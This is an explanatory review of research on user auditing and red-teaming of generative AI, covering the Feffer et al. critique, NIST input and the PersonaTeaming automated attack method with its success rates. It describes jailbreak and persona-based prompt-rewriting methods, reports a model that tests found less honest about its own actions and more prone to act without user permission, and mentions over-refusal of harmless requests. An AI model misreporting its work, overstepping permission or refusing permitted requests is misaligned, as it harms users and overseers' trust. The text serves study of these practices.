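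*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) adds AI help and a diagram of what the pictures contain. In a study, 24 people compared the tool with simpler versions. They examined the pictures by more criteria when AI suggested some, but bookmarked fewer findings per prompt (0.8 with the full tool, 1.2 with the simplest version). Part of the drop may be due to the order of the test, because everyone used the simplest version first and the full one last, when there was less left to find. More worryingly, many participants noticed mistakes in the AI's labels for the pictures, but only about half of them tried to correct the labels, and many ended up trusting wrong ones.

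### Labour, distress and company image

User audits can become unpaid labour for the companies whose products they improve. All 12 practitioners in the 2023 study said they paid user auditors, but they found it hard to set a fair rate for open-ended exploration. Students using WeAudit tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report, and some who filed few reports wrote ones that practitioners found especially valuable. Paying per report would therefore underpay careful people. Deng and colleagues say companies should also pay for the "invisible labor" of exploration, but they don't offer a formula.

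Auditing can also distress people, and those best able to recognise a harm are often those it hurts most. Deng and colleagues compare this risk with the psychological harm that content moderators suffer. They call for audits designed to reduce the burden and for research into relying less on vulnerable people. They suggest that computational methods might help, but warn that these methods could cause new harms. Kingsley and colleagues suggest recruiting "allies", such as people who know about bias in society. They also count people who often face discrimination as potential allies, so this approach could spare some vulnerable people by relying on other vulnerable people.

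A company can also invite users to audit its products to improve its image, then ignore the findings. One practitioner in the 2023 study warned of "ethics-washing" if a company fails to act on reports from its most marginalised users. Deng and colleagues accept that in user-engaged auditing the company still decides whether to act. They suggest borrowing another rule from bug bounties, which gives the company a fixed period to fix a problem before the user may publish it. In the WeAudit paper, Deng and colleagues also call for legal protection for outside auditors and for ways for users to organise independently of companies.

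## Red-teaming: a critique of the practice and a tool for it

Red-teaming is the probing of an AI system with adversarial inputs. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used a "red team" to model how the Soviet Union would behave and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer-security specialists later adopted the idea, using red teams to imagine a particular attacker and work out which weaknesses that attacker could exploit.

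A red-teaming exercise needs a threat model, a description of the risk the testers are looking for and what the imagined adversary can do. For a bank's chatbot, the adversary might be a customer who can only type messages and wants to see other people's account details. If the adversary is instead an employee who can tamper with the chatbot's training data, the testers need different tests.

Red-teaming looks for failures, while an audit also counts ordinary results. An auditor who asks an image generator for thirty doctors wants to know how often it draws women, so the ordinary pictures matter as much as the bad ones. For a red-teamer, one leaked bank account is a finding even if 10,000 other attempts failed. A red team's tally of failures is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary customers will meet one. The security researchers Wood and Duggan also warned in 2000 that people may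 share less about their system's weaknesses if they mistake red-teaming for an audit.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to develop guidelines for red-teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether the practice was defined clearly enough to base rules on. Deng was third of five authors on the published paper but was not listed on the first version, from January 2024, which had four.

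The team searched news stories and public reports for red-teaming exercises and analysed six. In five of them, companies tested their own systems: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The team also classified 104 research papers on red-teaming and on "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to break its safety rules.

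The six exercises had little in common beyond the name. One looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Developers hoped that a broad goal would lead testers to explore many risks, but some testers with little time kept returning to the same risk because it was an easy way to get harmful answers. Some companies picked experts, some recruited crowds, and some used language models as attackers. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two reports described six or seven months of testing before release.

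Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of harmful behaviour, and one of these released all 38,961 of its attacks. None reported its full cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that a company's own testers might never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest. They also suspected that outside testers who might recommend it usually have no power to enforce it.

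Their thesis is milder than the paper's title. In all six cases, red-teaming found harms that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the team accepts that companies may use it effectively internally. They object to presenting red-teaming, which public documents define only loosely, as a solution to every possible risk. They argue that this verges on security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

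There is good evidence that the term "red-teaming" is vague. If "we red-teamed the model" can mean forty minutes with a crowdworker or six months with specialists, a regulator learns almost nothing from it. The evidence that the practice is security theater is weaker, because whether the tests made the products much safer depends on what the companies then fixed, and they mostly didn't disclose that. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on disclosed details and that their six cases don't represent the full range of practice.

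The research papers raised another concern. Outside researchers had told companies about weaknesses, but most persisted. In one exception, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal its training data and warned OpenAI. The company changed ChatGPT only after they published the attack 90 days later.

### The question bank and the NIST workshop

Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise. Before starting, the organisers should say which version of the model they are testing, what the threat model is, who is on the team and why, and what would count as success. During the exercise, they should record the testers' instructions, tools, time and access to the model, and whether these resources resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should say who will see the findings, what the exercise cost, who must fix the problems, and how anyone will know that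 the fixes work.

Co-author Hoda Heidari helped organise a workshop that Carnegie Mellon held in February 2024 to help NIST with its guidelines, and presented an early form of these questions there. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), speakers from universities, NIST and companies including Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that the practice needed a working definition. They also wanted red teams to test whole systems as well as the models inside them. A chatbot's search tool or user interface can create a weakness that the model alone doesn't have. The speaker list includes Heidari and another co-author, Zachary Lipton, but not Deng.

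For the published paper, Feffer and colleagues analysed public comments that NIST had invited. Companies and civil-society groups also asked for clearer definitions in these comments, but they disagreed about the role of outsiders in red-teaming. Google wanted NIST to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to judge feasibility. Mozilla asked for independent testing, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted red-teamers who represent a system's expected users.

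### Are disputed harms a distraction?

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the 104 papers by whether people agree about the harm. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is or how dangerous it is, as with hate speech. A "consentive" risk is one that everyone recognises and no properly working model should ever produce, such as a leak of private data. By their count, 69 papers dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive risks, 14 with both and 2 with neither. They concluded that "undue effort" had gone into behaviour that may be acceptable in some contexts.

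The count isn't evidence that the effort was undue, because agreement about a harm doesn't determine how much damage it does or how much study it needs. A tester can check whether a leaked phone number is real, but has to do more work to find out who objects to a picture and why. User audits are also meant to find disputed harms. Participants in the study by Kingsley and colleagues disagreed about whether all-male pictures of doctors or professors were harmful, which makes the harm dissentive by definition. If effort spent on such harms is undue, then much of the effort behind WeAudit is undue too.

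The boundary between the two categories is also less firm than their names suggest. Feffer and colleagues class phishing messages as unacceptable in any situation, but a company that trains its staff to spot phishing needs realistic examples. They do describe the two categories as ends of a spectrum. They also say they pass no judgement on any category, which is hard to reconcile with calling the work on one of them undue.

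Their better argument is that a developer who trains a model to avoid every answer somebody might dislike risks overcorrecting. Earlier researchers had found models so cautious that they refused harmless requests, such as one about buying a can of Coke. Feffer and colleagues cite other researchers who suggest that testers define a harm and justify the definition before they start, which is good advice whether or not the harm is disputed.

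For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Those who reused a collection usually inherited its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. One person who did question it removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used collection, because its labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Another, working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. None of the 22 had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so the study is a better guide to academic practice than to company practice.

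### Replies from researchers and testers

Later writers have proposed different remedies for the vagueness. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of computer-security red-teaming, an approach that favours trained specialists. Three of the 2024 paper's authors also worked on this one, but Deng did not. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) instead argues for organising public participation so that communities' concerns shape the tests, which is closer to user auditing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. The center's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* calls red-teaming fundamental but warns that testing methods have not kept up with AI.

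The strongest support for the charge of security theater comes from testers in China. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who do red-teaming or work closely with it. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would be expensive to act on. One red team broke into the back end of a weather-forecasting system and found a way to pause the sensors. Managers ordered the team to stop because, a tester said, "they want the blue team to win."

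Other interviewees described testing to satisfy regulators. An outside expert who worked on a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, which would keep regulators away without making the product worse for customers.

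A test is close to pure security theater when managers have already chosen the winner. But we can't tell from these accounts how common such tests are. All the interviewees worked in China, where the rules for chatbots differ from those elsewhere. More than half had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers.

### Releases that companies have since stopped

One finding from 2024 no longer describes the industry, because companies have since held back models over what they learned before release. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing a large increase in its capabilities. It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a public release would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.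 The only earlier model not released publicly at first was OpenAI's GPT-2, which the company delayed in 2019 out of general caution.

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says that internal tests had found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it abandoned the release.

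OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, so insiders can help stop a release. It is less clear that red-teaming was responsible, since the reports refer more broadly to internal tests and capabilities. Zeff also calls OpenAI's decision rare. Both companies made the choice themselves, and the public knows their reasons mostly from what they chose to disclose, so the 2024 criticism of disclosure still applies.

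### PersonaTeaming

Human red-teaming is expensive and can be distressing, so researchers have built programs in which language models write the attacks. These programs vary the type of risk and the style of attack, but usually not who the attacker is. Deng began PersonaTeaming during the Apple internship to vary that too. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presented an early version at a workshop. The full paper, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, May 2026), adds a version that people can use interactively. Deng is first author of both, with co-authors from Apple and Carnegie Mellon.

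PersonaTeaming builds on RainbowPlus, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a set of harmful test requests to find versions that succeed and differ from one another. PersonaTeaming also gives the model a persona, a short description of an invented person, and has it rewrite the request from that person's point of view. Some personas are expert red-teamers and others are ordinary users. The team wrote four by hand and had a model generate others to suit each request.

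The table gives averages across six tested models. Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get an unsafe answer from the model. Diversity is higher when the prompts have fewer words in common.

| Method | Attack success rate | Prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| With the more successful handwritten expert | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| With generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
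| With generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

With generated expert personas, about 22% of prompts succeeded, up from 15%, and the prompts became more varied. One handwritten expert persona succeeded more often, but its prompts were more alike. Personas of ordinary users made the prompts more varied but barely raised the success rate, and the two handwritten user personas did slightly worse than no persona. The diversity score only compares wording, so a higher score doesn't show that the prompts uncovered more kinds of harm.

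Eleven practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative AI then tried the interactive version, writing their own personas and editing the prompts it generated. They all said that some prompts went in directions they wouldn't have thought of. Several used the program's suggestions to come up with new ideas when they were stuck, without following the suggestions closely.

The study can't show how much of this was due to the personas. Everyone first spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, then ten minutes using fixed categories of risk and attack. They used personas last, when they had already practised, and for thirty minutes, three times as long as either earlier session. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that practice and tiredness could both have affected the results, and call for an experiment that varies the order.

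Participants who edited the prompts more succeeded in more attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas succeeded in fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that further editing is the more productive strategy. But each edit is also another attempt, so participants who edited more may have had more successes just because they tried more often.

Ten of the eleven testers wrote at least one persona based on their own lives, but they were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when writing as "I". One said that "writing in third person made it feel more like an experiment." Deng and colleagues think this distance could protect testers from distress, but recognise that it may also make the prompts less like what real users would type.

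Personas based on race, religion or wealth can easily become stereotypes. One participant noticed that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Deng and colleagues say that such personas are meant to check whether a model is equally safe for everyone, and that nobody should read the results as a ranking of which groups make the best attackers. They recommend reporting the personas that failed as well as those that succeeded, and involving people from the groups portrayed when the stakes are high. However, a fair check of equal treatment would keep the request the same and change only the person making it. PersonaTeaming also rewrites the request, so a difference in results between two personas may come entirely from the new wording rather than from identity.

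### The question bank applied to PersonaTeaming

Although PersonaTeaming is a research method rather than a company's check on its own product, it is reasonable to apply the 2024 question bank to it, because the questions are meant for red-teaming activities in general and Deng is an author of both papers.

The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all of them already public. These models are now old (OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 by September 2026), so the success rates can't be taken as estimates for current products. Somebody would have to repeat the test to learn whether personas still help.

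The threat model is broad. The imagined adversary can only send text, and the harms come from up to 150 HarmBench requests, so what counts as harmful in the test depends on that collection. The question bank also includes a question about what level of risk is acceptable. Deng and colleagues don't set a threshold, so a rate of 0.223 can show that one method beat another but not that a model is too dangerous to use.

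In the automated test, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged whether the answers were unsafe, and was one of the six models under attack. It also judged the baseline, which makes the comparison fairer, but its judgments could still differ when prompts include a character. Some of the testers Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed also doubted that an unsafe-looking answer is always dangerous. A model asked how to make a weapon may give made-up instructions, and it can take a specialist to recognize them as fake.

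Deng and colleagues give the least detail about what happened after the red-teaming. They released their code, which lets others repeat the work, and offered advice on designing tools and personas. They report no repairs to the six models, none of which Apple makes, and don't name anyone responsible for repairs. This is normal for a paper about a method, but Feffer and colleagues criticised the same gap in the research they reviewed.

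The exercise also exposes a weakness in the question bank, which has no pass mark. A company could complete it by truthfully answering that two interns did the red-teaming in forty minutes, with no follow-up. Feffer and colleagues left scoring rubrics to future work.
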